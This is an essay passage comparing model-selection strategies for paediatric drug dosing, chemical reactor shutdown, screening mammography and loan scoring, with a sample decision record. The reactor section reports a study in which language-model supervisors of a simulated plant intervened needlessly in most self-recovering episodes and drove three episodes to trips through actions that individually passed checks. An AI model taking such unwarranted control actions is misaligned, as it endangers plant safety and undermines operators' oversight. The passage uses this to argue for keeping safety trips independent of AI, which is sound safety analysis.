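A company has tested an intravenous drug only in adults and must choose a dose for the first children to receive it. It needs a forecast for patients who are not in its data. A neural network's or decision tree's accuracy in predicting adults' results is no evidence about children. The company can't make a causal estimate from its records either, because no child could have received the drug. A trial in children will eventually be necessary, but the company needs a starting dose before it can run one.

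A mechanistic model can supply the starting dose. Suppose a 70 kg adult clears 4 litres of blood an hour, so 20 mg an hour produces the target concentration of 5 mg per litre. Pharmacologists often assume that clearance grows with body weight to the power of 0.75. For a 20 kg child:

clearance = 4 × (20 / 70)^0.75 ≈ 1.56 litres an hour

dose rate = 5 × 1.56 ≈ 7.8 mg an hour

Reducing the adult dose in proportion to weight would give only 5.7 mg an hour and a concentration of about 3.7. But the power of 0.75 is an assumption. Newborns have immature livers and kidneys, so their clearance might be only 40% of what the formula predicts. Their concentration would then be 12.5 instead of 5.

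The company should therefore start at half the calculated dose and measure the concentration in each child's blood. If 3.9 mg an hour produces 3.25 mg per litre, that child's clearance is 1.2 litres an hour and the right dose is 6 mg an hour. A doctor should approve each increase.

This design fits current regulatory advice. The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), non-binding guidance developed with regulators abroad, says a model's structure should agree with existing knowledge of the drug, the body and the disease. It asks companies to justify their main assumptions, consider alternatives, and assess whether the model and data are adequate for each intended use. It also says testing a model on independent data can be essential for some uses.

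If the measured concentrations are often far from the forecasts, the company has to revise the model or stop using it. The problem would be more serious if children responded differently from adults at the same concentration, because matching the adult concentration would then be the wrong goal. The company would need a trial that compares the effects of several doses in children.

### Shutting down a chemical reactor

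Some chemical reactions release heat, which speeds up the reaction and releases more heat. The plant must stop such a runaway almost every time, and it must take the steps in the right order for what the reactor is doing. Margetts (1987) explains that if something fails while workers are filling or emptying a batch reactor, the system should abandon its sequence and set the valves to their safe positions. During the reaction, alarms should first prompt the operator to act, and the system must stop the reaction if it passes the safe limits.

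An operator alone is too unreliable. *Control systems*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly about one time in ten, or at best one time in 100. The table applies these rates to a plant where a runaway starts once every two years. The failure rate for the automatic trip, which shuts down the reactor without human action, is illustrative.

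| Protection | Chance of failure | Average time between failed shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Typical operator | 1 in 10 | 20 years |
| Best operator | 1 in 100 | 200 years |
| Automatic trip | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 years |
| Typical operator, then automatic trip | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 years |

The last row is valid only if the operator's alarm and the trip fail independently. HSE therefore asks for protection that is sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls, and prefers simple technology to complex.

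An opaque predictor would have too few runaways to learn from. A language model could reason about unfamiliar faults, but *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) shows why it should not control the shutdown. Four model set-ups supervised a simulated plant through 156 episodes of 48 hours each. They could adjust targets, switch on prepared controls or order a shutdown, and a simulator checked most actions six hours ahead. The plant's automatic trips stayed in place.

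The models let the plant reach a trip in three episodes. They also intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes in which the plant would have recovered by itself. Under the same disturbances, full conventional control had no trips and no needless interventions. In all three failures, every action had passed its check, but together the actions drained or overfilled a vessel over many hours. This happened even though the simulator had access to the plant's exact state and the current disturbance, information that would not be available at a real plant.

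The models were better than a table of nine rules at finding causes. The main model's final diagnosis was correct in 67% of episodes, compared with 8% for the table. But its first diagnosis was correct in only 26%, so operators should treat its early advice cautiously.

The plant should use an automatic trip with its own sensors and valves, and a state machine that selects the right sequence for each phase. For a runaway, the sequence might stop the feed, turn on full cooling, and then inject a chemical that halts the reaction, with the stirrer running throughout to mix it in. The stirrer and pumps need backup power. A language model can suggest causes to the operator but should have no control over the trip. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA, ASD's ACSC and security agencies from five other countries, likewise says that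 language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

Engineers would have to change the design if tests showed that some runaways reach the temperature limit too late to stop. They could add a model of the reactor's heat balance that triggers the shutdown earlier, and keep the fixed limit as a backup.

### Reading screening mammograms

A breast-screening programme needs to find cancers at least as reliably as two radiologists do, without recalling more healthy women. It can measure whether it does this because later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers it missed. The evidence for keeping an opaque model comes from the MASAI trial, and Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider this kind of AI-supported screening for clinical use.

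In the trial, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If a tenth of women score 10, every 100 women need 90 + 20 = 110 readings instead of 200. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university also reports that screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group.

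The programme should copy this arrangement. It should not let the software clear women by itself, because the trial did not test that. Having two radiologists read every mammogram would also meet the requirement, but it would take much more work. An interpretable image model would need comparable evidence before it could replace the tested software.

The programme should return to two radiologists if interval cancers rise above 2.1 per 1,000 women, which is 20% above the rate with two radiologists in the trial. Among 50,000 women, that means about 106 cases instead of the 78 expected with AI. Those cancers can take two years to appear, so staff also need an earlier warning. For example, if the share of women scoring 10 drops from 10% to 3% after a scanner upgrade, the programme should have two radiologists read every mammogram until it finds out why.

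### Two rival ways to choose

Some researchers would start from a preferred kind of model instead of a list of requirements. Rudin prefers an interpretable model by default whenever it performs as well as a black box. Padmanabhan and colleagues make interpretable models the first choice in high-stakes clinical settings where safety and regulation require transparency, but advise against classical interpretable models when relationships are highly nonlinear.

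Lukas instead matches a model's complexity to the stability of its setting. The argument is that a flexible model learns many fine patterns, including temporary ones, and loses accuracy when those disappear. A simple model cannot represent most of them in the first place. Lukas's Regime Index gives a setting one point for each of these problems, or half a point for a mild one:

- Relationships in the data change within two to five years.
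- Models do not transfer between institutions.
- There are fewer than 100 cases for each variable that matters.
- The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one, or experts disagree about it.
- Nobody can write down the causes well enough to build them into the model.

A score of 3 or more calls for a simple model, and a score of 1 or less favours a complex one. Between these scores, the complex model must beat a simple one on data from changed conditions. If relationships in the data change within two to five years, the complex model must pass this test even when the score is 1 or less.

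In the following comparison, the loan score is Lukas's and the others are illustrative.

| Case | Choice from the requirements | Interpretable by default | Regime Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Scorecard | Same | 3: simple model |
| Children's dose | Mechanistic model with blood tests | Any readable model that predicts adults well | 1 to 2: complex model, or test both |
| Reactor | Independent trip and ordered steps | Readable control logic | 2: test both |
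| Mammograms | Opaque model with radiologists | Readable model if equally accurate | 1 to 1.5: complex model, or test both |

The default rule gives the wrong answer for the children's dose if it leads the company to a readable decision tree fitted to adults. The index also does badly on this case. Because the drug's chemistry is stable and well understood, the only point the case is certain to score is for missing data, and a low score favours a complex model. Yet Lukas's own text recommends a mechanistic model for dosing, which is better advice. For the reactor, neither the rule nor the index would reveal that the trip and the ordinary controls share a power supply.

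Under the default rule, a mammography programme would keep the tested software only until somebody builds an equally accurate readable model. Building one takes expert work, and a programme with good trial results does not have to wait for it before using the software.

The evidence for the index is weaker than its main result suggests. Lukas reports that the index pointed to the better kind of model in 13 of 15 fields. Five of those 13 are fields like board games and translation, where complex models were already clearly ahead. In the ten unstable fields, Lukas generally counted the model that lost less accuracy as the better one. The simple model won in intensive care, for example, even though its lowest AUC was 0.716 and the neural network's was 0.740, and a hospital would usually want the more accurate model.

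Simple models did better under changed conditions in six of the ten fields, tied in one and did worse in three. In one of those six, the comparison was with Epic's first sepsis model, which Lukas treats as deep learning although it was a logistic regression.

When two designs meet every requirement at similar cost, the organisation should choose the readable one, because people can find its mistakes more easily. Anyone considering an opaque model should run Lukas's test on data from a later year or another site.

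### The decision record

A written record lets a reviewer who wasn't involved in the choice judge it. The FDA guidance includes a good template for drug models. It starts with the same four items as the agency's draft AI framework, from the question of interest to the consequence of a wrong decision. Companies fill these in at the planning stage, along with the criteria for success, and add the results later. Setting the criteria first makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test. The template has no rows for an owner or a review date, so other organisations should add them.

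The lender's record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to refuse a personal loan of up to $20,000 |
| Requirement | AUC of at least 0.68 on last year's loans; every refusal states a reason the applicant can check |
| Options considered | Scorecard; opaque model with SHAP; written income limit; loan officers alone |
| Reasons for rejection | Opaque model: 9 wrong reasons in 300 refusals. Income limit: AUC of 0.58. Officers alone: two officers disagreed on 22% of the same files |
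| Evidence for the choice | The scorecard's AUC was 0.69; applicants identified the fact to contest in 46 of 50 trial letters |
| Still unknown | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Owner | Maria Chen, head of consumer lending, who can suspend the scorecard |
| Next review | 1 February 2028 |
| Events that force an earlier review | AUC falls below 0.66; five successful appeals on the same ground; a change in credit law; a new data supplier |
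| Finding that would reverse the choice | An opaque model saves at least $400,000 a year on later loans, with no wrong reasons in 300 refusals |

An annual review suits lending because, by Lukas's rough estimate, a credit model loses half its advantage over a very basic forecast in about two years. The reactor's record would list different events, such as a new chemical, a failed test of the trip or a change in official advice. The plant's owner should also check the design against the new guidance on AI that HSE plans to publish in 2026/27.
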